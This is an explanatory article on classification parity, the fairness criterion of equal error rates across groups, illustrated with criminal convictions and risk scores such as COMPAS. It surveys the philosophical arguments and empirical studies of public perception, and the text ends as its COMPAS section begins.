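# Classification Parity: Equal Error Rates as a Test of Fairness in Risk Scores and Criminal Convictions

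## What does classification parity require?

Classification parity is a fairness criterion for procedures that sort people into two classes, such as borrowers who will or will not repay a loan, or defendants who are or are not guilty. A procedure meets the criterion when it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every relevant group. For example, innocent defendants of different races are equally likely to be convicted, and guilty defendants of different races are equally likely to escape conviction. Computer scientists and statisticians developed most current versions of the idea in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute over software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some philosophers have since defended a version of it, while others have argued that a perfectly fair procedure can violate it.

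### Two kinds of error

A binary classifier is any procedure that takes information about a person and returns one of two answers. It can be a computer program, a questionnaire with a scoring key or a person using judgment. By convention, one answer is called "positive", which doesn't mean it is good. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, 2017) call failure on parole the positive outcome because the assessment is meant to predict failure, though they note that the labels are arbitrary. In a criminal court, it is natural to let "positive" mean guilty.

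Every defendant has a true status and receives a verdict, which makes four possible outcomes:

| | Convicted | Acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | true positive | false negative |
| Innocent | false positive | true negative |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the trait, here the share of defendants who are guilty. The false positive rate is the share of innocent defendants whom the court convicts, and the false negative rate is the share of guilty defendants whom it acquits. Each error rate is calculated from only one row of the table. If a court tries 100 innocent people and convicts 5 of them, its false positive rate is 5%, however many guilty people it tries.

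Many classifiers first give each person a score and then apply a threshold. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of instruments that predict reoffending, Chouldechova (2017) labels everyone whose score exceeds the threshold high-risk and the rest low-risk. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for scores such as the FICO credit score. In a criminal trial, the strength of the evidence is the score and the standard of proof is the threshold. A higher standard acquits more innocent people but also more guilty ones. To reduce both errors at once, a court needs better evidence.

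### The trial as a classifier

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, treat a criminal trial as a black-box algorithm that sorts defendants into the convicted and the acquitted. They call this an idealisation.

The false positive rate at trial leaves out guilty pleas, which account for most criminal convictions in the United States. An innocent person who pleads guilty for fear of a longer sentence isn't counted as a false positive at trial, so that rate can be low even if many innocent people go to prison through pleas. The classifier could be defined more broadly to cover everything from charge to judgment, but it would then include the defendants' own choices.

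Two juries that hear the same evidence may also disagree about whether it is enough to convict, whereas a risk score applies one formula to everybody. An error rate for the trial system is therefore an average over many juries, each with its own threshold. The average includes only defendants, and police and prosecutors largely determine the base rate of guilt among them by deciding who becomes a defendant.

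The hardest part of measuring error rates in trials is that nobody learns for certain who was guilty. Predictions of reoffending can be checked later, and the data that Chouldechova used record whether each person reoffended within two years. No comparable later event settles who committed a past crime. Exonerations expose some wrongful convictions, but only those that somebody investigated. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) points out that comparing error rates requires reliable "ground truth", which is not always available. Comparing how often each group receives the favourable decision does not require it, and many legal and professional frameworks rely on that cruder test. Even for risk scores, the ground truth is imperfect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) notes that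 black and white Americans who commit the same minor offence often face different chances of arrest, which makes arrest a distorted record of offending.

### The criterion and its many names

Let A stand for a defendant's group (1 or 0), Y for the truth (1 if guilty, 0 if innocent) and C for the verdict (1 if convicted, 0 if acquitted). Classification parity consists of two equations:

P(C=1 | A=1, Y=0) = P(C=1 | A=0, Y=0)

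P(C=1 | A=1, Y=1) = P(C=1 | A=0, Y=1)

The vertical bar means "given that". The equation with Y=0 means that an innocent defendant has the same probability of conviction in either group, so the false positive rates are equal. The equation with Y=1 means that a guilty defendant also has the same probability of conviction in either group. Since guilty defendants are either convicted or acquitted, this makes the false negative rates equal. Di Bello and colleagues give the Y=0 equation as the usual definition. They use it as the model for their own causal formula, which describes what would happen if one changed a defendant's group.

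Hardt and colleagues express both equations as a single condition, that verdict and group are statistically independent given the truth. A court may convict a larger share of one group than of another, provided that the difference comes entirely from a difference in guilt. Statistical parity (or demographic parity) would instead require the court to convict the same share of each group whatever the facts. Hardt and colleagues object that this would rule out even a perfect predictor wherever base rates differ. A perfect predictor always satisfies classification parity, because its error rates are zero for every group.

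Classification parity compares error rates between groups and sets no minimum accuracy. A court that convicted every defendant would pass, with a false positive rate of 100% in each group, and so would a court that decided by tossing a coin. A group's false positive rate also need not equal its false negative rate. Berk and colleagues point out that only the comparison between groups matters.

The two equations must hold separately, and a single number that combines them can hide a failure. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) measures departures from parity with a formula that adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates before taking the absolute value. Suppose a court convicts innocent members of one group 10 percentage points more often than innocent members of the other, and acquits guilty members of that group 10 points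 less often. The gaps cancel and the formula gives zero, although the court treats that group more harshly in both respects.

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complain of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". Hardt and colleagues call the criterion equalized odds, Chouldechova calls it error rate balance, and *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls it separation. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, call a violation of it disparate mistreatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel use "classification parity" more broadly, for equality in any measure computed from the four-cell table, including the share of people classified as positive. Di Bello and colleagues reserve the term for equal false positive and false negative rates, the narrower sense that matters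 for criminal convictions.

Weaker versions equalise only one rate. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studies "predictive equality", which equalises only false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues propose "equal opportunity", which applies only to people for whom Y=1. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) still presents equalized odds as a combination of the two.

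The term "equal opportunity" can mislead in a criminal setting. Hardt and colleagues think of Y=1 as the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan, so their condition means that everyone who would repay has the same chance of getting the loan. In a trial Y=1 is guilt, and the innocent have the claim to better treatment. Taken literally, equal opportunity would mean that the guilty of each group have equal chances of acquittal, but the idea behind it fits equal false positive rates far better. Some authors, including Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, use the name for equal false positive rates, so it is worth checking which outcome an author has coded as 1 before comparing results.

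### Chance, and which groups count

The criterion concerns expected or long-run rates, and the rates observed in a particular year may differ from these by chance. Suppose that every innocent defendant runs a 10% risk of conviction, whatever their group, and that a court tries 20 innocent people from each of two groups. The expected number of wrongful convictions is two in each group, but the chance that both groups end up with the same number is only about 21%. The observed rates will therefore differ roughly four times out of five, even though the risks are identical. Chance can also make the observed rates equal when the risks differ. For this reason Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, states all such criteria in terms of probabilistic expectation. He takes the probabilities to be objective chances where a process is truly chancy, and otherwise the degrees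 of belief of a reasonable person who knows how the algorithm works. An observed gap is thus evidence of a violation, and the strength of that evidence depends on the number of cases.

The criterion also needs a list of groups, and the list cannot include every group. If all the innocent people whom a court has wrongly convicted counted as a group, its false positive rate would be 100%, while the rate among all other innocent defendants would be zero. Kearns and colleagues use this construction to show that any imperfect classifier would be unfair to some group if every subset of the population counted. Di Bello and colleagues therefore limit the criterion to groups defined by protected attributes, such as race or gender, and to other socially salient groups, such as those defined by socio-economic status or level of education. A group is socially salient if membership in it shapes how people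 are treated across much of social life.

Checking parity for only a short list of groups can hide unequal error rates in their subgroups, a problem Kearns and colleagues call fairness gerrymandering. In a version of their example set in a court, race (black or white) and sex are evenly split and unrelated to each other, and guilt is unrelated to both. The court convicts every black man and every white woman and acquits everyone else. Among innocent defendants, the conviction rate is 50% for black people, white people, men and women. The court therefore passes the test for race and for sex, even though it convicts every innocent black man and acquits every innocent black woman.

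As a remedy, Kearns and colleagues propose checking a large family of subgroups, each defined by a simple rule on the protected attributes. They prove that such a check is computationally hard in the worst case. On a real dataset about communities and crime, they still trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across every group that a weighted combination of 18 protected attributes can pick out. Choosing those attributes requires a judgment about which group differences matter morally, so people who agree on the two equations may still disagree about which attributes to include.

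### False positives and false discoveries

Suppose a court tries 1,000 defendants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In group A, 800 are guilty and 200 innocent, and the court convicts 640 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent. In group B, 500 are guilty and 500 innocent, and the court convicts 400 of the guilty and 50 of the innocent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of guilt | 80% | 50% |
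| False positive rate | 20 of 200 = 10% | 50 of 500 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 160 of 800 = 20% | 100 of 500 = 20% |
| Innocent share of the convicted | 20 of 660 = 3.0% | 50 of 450 = 11.1% |

The court satisfies classification parity exactly, but a convict from group B is almost four times as likely to be innocent as a convict from group A. The last row gives the false discovery rate, the share of convicted people who are innocent. It has the same numerator as the false positive rate, the number of innocent people convicted, but it is divided by the number of people convicted instead of the number of innocent people. An innocent person about to stand trial has reason to care about the false positive rate, which is their risk of conviction. The false discovery rate matters to someone who wants to know what share of prisoners are innocent.

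The two come apart because the false discovery rate depends on the base rate. If p is the base rate of guilt,

false discovery rate = FPR × (1 − p) / [FPR × (1 − p) + (1 − FNR) × p]

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For group A this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.64), and for group B it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40). Group B has more innocent defendants, so the same 10% risk produces more wrongful convictions there, and it has fewer guilty ones to make up the rest of the convicted.

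Equalising the false discovery rates would make the error rates unequal. To match group A's 3.0% while still convicting 400 guilty members of group B, the court could convict only 12 or 13 innocent ones. An innocent member of group B would then have about a 2.5% risk of conviction, compared with 10% for an innocent member of group A.

Berk and colleagues construct a similar case with parole, in which half of 1,000 women and two thirds of 1,500 men fail. The algorithm has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 40% for both sexes. But 40% of the women it predicts will fail actually succeed, compared with 25% of the men. Berk and colleagues use "conditional procedure error" for error rates among people with the same actual outcome, and "conditional use error" for error rates among people with the same prediction, which is all that an official has when making a decision. They avoid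 the shorter and widely used term "false discovery rate" because it belongs to statistical hypothesis testing.

The two rates are easily confused. As of June 2026, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait out of all those predicted to have it, which is the false discovery rate. By that definition, the court in the example would have "false positive rates" of 3.0% and 11.1% and would fail the test, although it actually passes. Earlier, the same entry correctly describes the comparison as one between black and white people who did not go on to reoffend.

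A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. If 60% of white defendants with a risk score of 7 reoffend, for instance, then 60% of black defendants with a score of 7 do too. Calibration tends to conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ between groups.

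## Why do equal error rates seem fair?

Calibration is appealing because a score should mean the same thing whatever a person's race. Equal error rates appeal to people for several separate reasons. Some want courts to treat people who behaved alike the same way. Others care about how the risk of wrongful conviction is spread among innocent people, or how much weight a decision-maker gives to each kind of mistake. Still others see a gap in error rates mainly as a sign that something has gone wrong elsewhere. These reasons support different parts of the criterion, and a person can accept one without the rest.

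### Treating people who behaved alike in the same way

If two defendants of different races are both innocent, neither has done anything to justify a conviction, so it seems wrong for a court to expose one of them to a greater chance of it. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, quotes a similar point from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan about average risk scores. If people who will not reoffend get higher scores on average in one group than in another, those in the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores".

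The same reasoning applies to the guilty. Two people who committed the same crime are alike in the respect that matters, so a court shouldn't be more lenient to one because of his race. The like-treatment principle therefore supports both requirements of classification parity, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of treating like cases alike also supports the rival criterion. Two defendants can be alike in what they did or in the evidence against them, and a judge sees only the evidence. A judge who treats everyone with the same evidence the same way is therefore also following the principle, even if error rates differ between two groups. To justify equal error rates, the principle needs to be combined with a reason to compare people by what they did, which the judge does not know.

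Hellman argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them, and that the same belief can call for different actions. In her example, a juror is 75% confident that John punched Bill. If the state is prosecuting John for assault, the juror should vote to acquit. If Bill is suing John for damages, the juror should find John liable, because a civil case requires only that he more likely than not did it. The standards differ because mistakes are more serious in a criminal trial. Hellman concludes that a measure of belief, such as calibration, is poorly suited to judging fair treatment.

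Poor calibration can lead directly to unequal treatment, so the distinction between belief and action does not by itself favour equal error rates. *Fairness in machine learning* (Long 2020) describes a risk score of 8 that goes with an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black ones. Judges who don't know this detain everyone with a score of 8 or more. Among the defendants detained with a score of 8, 40% of the black defendants would not have been rearrested, compared with 20% of the white defendants. The judges are in effect detaining black defendants at a lower risk of rearrest than white ones.

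### Sharing the risk of a wrongful conviction

A court can't promise innocent defendants that it will never convict them by mistake, but it might promise that they will all run the same risk, whoever they are. This idea supports equal false positive rates. Equal false negative rates need a different justification, because the guilty have no claim to a fair share of mistaken acquittals.

In *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a right weaker than a right to equal risk of wrongful conviction. He distinguished the bare harm of punishment, such as the loss of liberty, from the further moral harm that an innocent person suffers because the punishment is unjust. He argued that defendants have a right to procedures that give this moral harm its proper weight, and the same weight for everyone, but no right to the most accurate trial money could buy,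 since a community may reasonably spend its money on other things.

A legislature can care equally about every innocent defendant and still leave some at greater risk of wrongful conviction. Suppose it funds every trial alike and sets one standard of proof, but eyewitnesses are worse at telling members of one group apart. Innocent members of that group will be wrongly convicted more often. Under Dworkin's principle, they have a complaint only if the legislature would have done more about the same problem in another group. Under a comparative right to equal risk, such as the right to equal protection that the philosophers Di Bello and O'Neil defend, the higher risk is itself grounds for complaint.

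Equal risk for groups also doesn't guarantee equal risk for individuals. Suppose every innocent member of one group has a 10% risk of conviction, while in a second group half of the innocent have no risk and the other half have a 20% risk. Both groups have a false positive rate of 10%, but some innocent people in the second group face twice the risk of those in the first. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) make this point in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, where they compare error rates with the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. Broome holds that when people have equally strong claims to a good that can't go to all of them, each should get an equal chance of it. Equal error rates don't guarantee this, because they only average the chances within each group.

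Long thinks that the intuition about equal risk comes from a different kind of case. He imagines a caving trip that is safe only for people under six feet tall. There are 50 men and 100 women who are short enough, but the organisers have room for only 120 people. A fair lottery would give each of the 150 the same one-in-five chance of exclusion. The share of eligible people the lottery excludes is calculated like a false positive rate, and in this case it clearly should be equal for men and women.

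Now suppose the organisers don't know anyone's height and must guess it from stride length. Men are taller on average, so a single cut-off will wrongly exclude a larger share of short men than of short women. To equalise the two shares, the organisers would have to exclude some women while admitting men with the same stride who are just as likely to be too tall. According to Long, if a short man's stride goes with an 80% chance of being too tall, excluding him carries a 20% risk of a mistake. Excluding a short woman with the same stride carries the same risk, so the man can't complain that the cut-off is unfair to men.

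The disagreement is about when to assess the risk. Once the organisers have measured a stride, the chance of a mistake depends on that stride, as Long says. Before they measure it, a short man who knows only his sex and height has a higher chance of exclusion than a short woman, and the false positive rate describes that chance. Loi and colleagues use this earlier sense of risk when they compare the prospects of a generic member of each group. An innocent person who fears a false accusation is in the same position, because they know they are innocent but not what evidence will turn up against them. Long's argument shows that a court cannot hand out equal risks as an organiser hands out lottery tickets, but it does not show that the earlier risk is unreal or that nobody has reason to care about it.

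### Weighing mistakes equally

Anyone who sets a threshold has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Airport officials search people on slight suspicion, because a needless search does little harm and a missed terrorist could kill many people. Criminal courts treat punishing an innocent person as the worse mistake. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hellman argues that a fair decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake the same way for every group.

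If a court demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt against white defendants but convicted black defendants whenever their guilt was more likely than not, everybody would recognise this as discrimination. Hellman argues that one can describe a standard of proof either by the confidence it requires or by the ratio of mistakes it allows. If requiring unequal confidence is discriminatory, then allowing unequal ratios of mistakes seems to be too. She therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, and calls equality in this ratio "error ratio parity".

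Her measure is weaker than classification parity. A court that convicts 10% of the innocent and acquits 20% of the guilty in one group, and 5% and 10% in another, has the same ratio of error rates in both. But innocent people in the first group are twice as likely to be convicted. Someone who cares about sharing that risk would object to this court, but someone who cares only about the balance between the two kinds of mistake would not.

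Blackstone's saying compares numbers of people, while Hellman's measure compares rates. The court in the earlier example had the same error rates for groups A and B, but in group A it acquitted eight guilty people for every innocent person it convicted, and in group B only two. So a court can satisfy both classification parity and error ratio parity and still have very different Blackstone ratios for the two groups.

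Hellman herself says that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but are not in themselves unfair. A group's ratio depends on both the court's standard of proof and the strength of the evidence against the group's members. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, the court would probably free nearly all of them, however it weighed convicting the innocent against freeing the guilty.

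An example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people from each of two groups. The evidence against each defendant is either strong or weak. In both groups, 90% of defendants facing strong evidence are guilty, as are 30% of those facing weak evidence. The court convicts everyone facing strong evidence and nobody else.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with strong evidence against them | 600 | 200 |
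| Defendants with weak evidence against them | 400 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 60 of 340 = 17.6% | 20 of 580 = 3.4% |
| False negative rate | 120 of 660 = 18.2% | 240 of 420 = 57.1% |

The court applied one standard to everyone, yet the ratio of the two rates is about 1 to 1 in group X and about 1 to 17 in group Y. Someone who saw only these ratios might wrongly conclude that the court cared far more about protecting the innocent in group Y.

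The philosophers Babic and Johnson King take a closely related view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group that an algorithm scores. To detect unequal care, they compare the groups' ratios of false positives to false negatives. They treat a difference as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which stands unless someone can explain the difference. A single standard of proof, as in the example of groups X and Y, would be one such explanation. On this view, unfairness is a lack of equal care, so a decision-maker who cares equally about both groups can be fair even if the groups' error rates differ.

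Lazar and Stone, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could have improved it without unreasonably worsening the predictions for others. Under their test, some gaps in accuracy would not be unfair because nobody could reasonably close them. A model could also be unfair even if the ratio between the two kinds of mistake were the same for every group, if it made more mistakes of both kinds about a disadvantaged group and better data would have prevented them.

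### A warning that outsiders can check

A gap in error rates may be a sign of unfairness even if it is not unfair in itself. Hellman gives two reasons why a gap between racial groups calls for investigation.

One is that the data may be wrong, since arrests are a distorted record of offending. Hellman cites the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who recommends that predictive tools use only arrests for serious violent crime, because those records are likely to be more reliable.

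Accurate data may also record an earlier injustice. Suppose that people who left school early are more likely to reoffend, and that many black people left early because their schools were bad. A tool that uses schooling to predict reoffending harms them a second time for having had bad schools. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". She applies the term to a parole board that keeps prisoners in longer because they suffered abuse as children, even if abuse does make reoffending more likely.

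If a difference in base rates produced the gap in error rates, investigators could study the base rates directly. Hellman argues that the gap is still useful because it shows how the difference affects people, and so how much is at stake if the data are wrong. That is a reason to spend money on better data. But someone who already knows that the base rates differ, and why, will learn little more from the error rates.

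Long denies that unequal false positive rates are unfair in themselves, but he accepts much of this. He says that unequal rates can be evidence of poor calibration, different base rates or both, and that they often give us reason to look harder at a procedure. He adds that needless detentions may do more damage when they are concentrated in one community. Each further mistake there would then be worse, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining its members. Employers or neighbours might also draw harmful conclusions about a whole group from its high false positive rate.

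An outsider can calculate error rates without knowing how a system works, using only each person's group, how the system classified them and what turned out to be true. This matters when the maker keeps the method secret, as does the owner of COMPAS, the risk software that set off the 2016 dispute. Loi and colleagues note that such a test normally works only in retrospect, which suits risk scores better than verdicts. Errors in the record can also mislead the outsider. If the police tend to miss white reoffenders, the record will list some of them as people who stayed out of trouble, and correct high-risk classifications will look like false positives.

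### Fair equality of chances

Loi and colleagues give the most systematic defence of the idea that groups should have equal prospects. Their defence applies to imperfect procedures, which are meant to reach a result we can define as just in advance but sometimes fail to. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure because it is meant to convict all the guilty and nobody else. An election is not, because no candidate's victory counts as the just result before people vote.

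Their principle uses three variables. J, the justifier, is whatever justifies giving people different outcomes. It may be need, effort, guilt or something else, depending on one's theory of justice. G is the person's socially salient group, and U is the benefit or harm that the person receives. A procedure gives people fair equality of chances if, for any two groups g and g′ and any value j of the justifier,

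E(U | G=g, J=j) = E(U | G=g′, J=j)

where E stands for the expected value, or the average over many cases. Equally deserving people must have the same expected benefit or harm whichever group they belong to.

Everything else that affects the outcome counts as luck, and the principle allows luck as long as it favours no socially salient group. Suppose a procedure acquits innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates. The extra convictions are unjust to the people convicted, but the procedure may still be fair, because birthdays don't shape social life as race does. A lottery is always fair by this standard, although it will often give people things they don't deserve. Loi and colleagues present the principle as a necessary condition of fairness and leave open whether fairness requires anything else.

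In a trial, let J be guilt and let U depend only on whether the court convicts. The formula then requires classification parity, meaning that the probability of conviction is the same across groups among innocent defendants and also among guilty defendants. Loi and colleagues prove that the formula is equivalent to classification parity for any decision between two options in which the decision is the benefit or harm and the truth about the person is the justifier.

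Both conditions matter. If a court convicts 10% of the innocent in each group but gives one group's convicts longer sentences, the error rates are equal, yet an innocent member of that group faces more expected harm. This satisfies classification parity, but it would violate fair equality of chances if U included sentence length.

With other choices for J and U, the principle supports a criterion close to calibration. Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive racing cars and advises the riskier ones not to race. They assume that everyone advised to race has an equal claim to survive, and that those who race against the advice have a weaker claim. The justifier is now the advice, and the benefit is survival. Fairness then requires that drivers who get the same advice survive at the same rate in every group. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral theory to make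 the example work.

They argue for the principle from intuition and from its fit with other judgments. In their main example, a society convicts 30% of its innocent black men and 20% of its innocent white men. They find this *pro tanto* unfair, meaning that it counts against the system even if other considerations might outweigh it. They find it unfair in the same way if 80% of needy boys but only 70% of needy girls receive welfare. They add that such inequalities still seem unfair when race or sex did not cause them, as long as the real cause has a lasting link to race or sex.

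This last claim is the controversial one. Suppose that a teacher marks young students' essays inaccurately, and that one religious group has more young members than others. The teacher will make more mistakes about that group, although religion played no part in the marking. Some philosophers would say that the marking is unfair only to the young. Loi and colleagues reply that it is also unfair to the religious group, provided that the link between age and religion is a stable feature of the society, because they think inequality between socially salient groups matters morally. They acknowledge that they do not try to establish this from first principles. The formula makes their intuition precise, but it gives little reason to accept that intuition to someone who does not already share it.

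### When a positive result brings a benefit

In all of the court examples, a false positive gravely harms the defendant. Long tests the intuition by changing what happens to people with high scores. COMPAS estimates the chance of rearrest, and black defendants in the data had a higher rearrest rate than white ones. If judges detained everybody above a certain score, they would therefore detain a larger share of the black defendants who would not have been rearrested than of the white defendants who would not have been. If officials instead gave everybody above that score a cash payment, the higher false positive rate among black defendants would mean that more of them received money intended for people at greater risk.

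To equalise the false positive rates, the officials would have to set a higher qualifying score for black defendants. Some of them would then get nothing while white defendants with the same chance of rearrest received the cash. Long thinks fairness clearly gives no reason to do this. In his view, equal false positive rates looked attractive in the original dispute because the group with the higher base rate was also the disadvantaged one. Equalising the rates there would have meant detaining fewer black people, but it no longer helps them when a high score brings cash instead of detention.

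Mayson argued in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that officials should respond to risk with support rather than restraint wherever they can. Under that approach, people with high scores would get help, and a group with more false positives would get more of it.

Hellman makes a related point with an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's. She says we can't tell whether this is unfair to the men until we know whether the mistakes raise or lower their marks. Who has a complaint depends on what a mistake does to people as well as how often the system makes it.

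A defender of classification parity can answer that other people now have the complaint. When a positive result brings money, the harmful mistake is the false negative, which leaves a high-risk person without help. With a single qualifying score and a lower base rate among white defendants, officials would miss a larger share of the white defendants who went on to be rearrested. Those people could complain that they needed the money just as much and had a smaller chance of getting it.

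Loi and colleagues accept this consequence. In one of their examples, a city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early, and they argue that fairness requires equal error rates for black and white children. If black children are more likely to leave school, the city can achieve this only if the white recipients are, on average, less likely to leave than the black recipients. They find this somewhat counterintuitive but think every option in such cases is counterintuitive in some way. Long would treat this result as a reason to reject the principle. Long's example is less troubling for people who object to false positives because of the harm they do, since they have no reason to equalise mistaken gifts and can still insist on equalising mistaken convictions.

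### Do people share the intuition?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what seems fair, and several researchers have asked the public. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues ran an experiment with 502 American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They told participants that a city was considering a computer model to decide which defendants accused of non-violent crimes should get bail. Each participant compared two models. One treated black and white defendants equally in one respect and unequally in another, and the second did the reverse. The researchers chose the two respects at random from four: overall accuracy, the false positive rate, the share of defendants who got bail, and whether the model used race. They also varied which race the inequality hurt.

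A false positive was a defendant whom the model denied bail but who would have come to trial. The false positive rates were 45% for one race and 24% for the other in the unequal version, and 35% for both in the equal version. Accuracy was 79% for one race and 53% for the other in the unequal version, and 61% for both in the equal version. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, a statistically significant trend. The preference was not overwhelming, and in each of the six pairings sizeable minorities strongly preferred each side. Participants also tended to see bias in a model that gave bail to equal shares of both races but wrongly denied it to more black defendants.

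These results support the intuition to a degree. However, the alternative was equal overall accuracy, not calibration, so participants did not choose between the two criteria at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. Harrison and colleagues also left out full classification parity because they thought more complex definitions were too hard to explain briefly. Some participants called a model unfair even though they thought it was unbiased, in some cases because its false positive rates were equal but high. For most pairings, participants preferred a human judge to either model.

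In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) preregistered the hypothesis that most people would favour equal error rates in criminal cases. They recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for a scenario about predicting crime and another 100 for one about predicting skin cancer. Each screen showed ten imaginary people of different races and sexes, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two algorithms with equal overall accuracy. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. After at most 20 choices, a statistical procedure estimated which of four definitions of fairness best matched each participant's answers.

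| Definition that matched the participant's choices | Crime prediction | Cancer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares predicted positive (statistical parity) | 80% | 73% |
| Equal overall error | 0% | 3% |
| Equal false discovery rates | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No confident match | 14% | 24% |

Statistical parity won easily. Harrison and colleagues note that their own findings differ, and the two studies do conflict. If most people wanted only equal outcomes, few should have seen bias in a bail model that had equal outcomes but unequal error rates.

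The difference in method may explain part of the conflict. Srivastava and colleagues did not include equal false positive rates among the four definitions in their main test, so no participant could match it. When they dropped statistical parity and added equal false positive rates and other definitions, they could not confidently match most participants with any definition. Their participants also had to work out the rates from ten small figures, where it is easiest to count how many members of each group an algorithm flags. Harrison and colleagues gave participants the percentages. Srivastava and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation with a version that displayed the calculated rates, and 17 of 20 participants still matched statistical parity for crime. Only 9 of 20 did for cancer, and a sample of 20 is too small to support a firm conclusion.

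In a separate question, Srivastava and colleagues asked people to choose between three algorithms for screening patients. One was 94% accurate overall, with 99% accuracy for men and 89% for women. Another was 86% accurate for both, and the third fell in between. People gave more weight to accuracy when the disease was skin cancer rather than flu, and when a prediction of crime would determine jail time rather than the amount of bail. Higher stakes therefore made people more willing to tolerate inequality. This is a difficulty for the view that equal error rates matter most where mistakes are worst, although the question concerned overall accuracy and not the two error rates separately.

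In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues interviewed eight social-work students, most of whom had professional experience, and four parents for about 90 minutes each. The interviews concerned a tool that predicts which reports of child abuse are high-risk, modelled on one used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Eight of the twelve participants agreed that a fair algorithm should have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups such as races and age groups. Participants supported statistical parity in 43% of their answers and leaving group membership out of the calculation in 42%.

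Many participants wanted accuracy to be equal across groups and as high as possible, and they generally opposed making predictions worse for one group to match another. One rejected equal error rates for this reason, while another also opposed lowering accuracy but still endorsed them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants interpreted the question "should a fair algorithm have equal error rates?" differently. Some took it to ask whether equal rates are enough for fairness, others whether fairness requires them, and others whether somebody should force the algorithm to have them. With only twelve participants, the eight in favour tell us little about the public, but yes or no answers in a larger survey can also reflect different readings of the question.

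One participant who supported equal error rates was asked whether a difference in them was unfair, and replied that "it depends on why the difference is there". Tong, Jung and colleagues tested that idea in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026). In the winter of 2023–24, they surveyed 85 people, recruited mainly through university mailing lists and data-science groups. Participants read about a system that predicts cancer in two races. In a typical question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems on a seven-point scale: 88% accuracy for both races, 83% for both, or 88% for A and 78% for B. Other questions changed the gap between the races or left it out, and varied how much more training data Race A had.

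Participants preferred systems with equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they knew nothing about those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants often judged the system that kept the difference to be fairer. They found a gap more acceptable if the disease seemed harder to predict in one race, and less acceptable if the designers had collected too little data about that race. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence against assuming that people always want parity. But they measured reactions to overall accuracy, which does not distinguish missed cancers from false alarms, as classification parity does.

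## What happened when the test was applied to a risk algorithm?

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that courts across the United States consult, was biased against black defendants. Its main evidence was that COMPAS failed classification parity. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS (now called Equivant), replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both races. Both sides had their main numbers right. Within months, several researchers had proved that an imperfect tool cannot normally pass both tests when the groups have different base rates.

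### What ProPublica counted

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based largely on criminal history, age and answers to a questionnaire. Race is not an input. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

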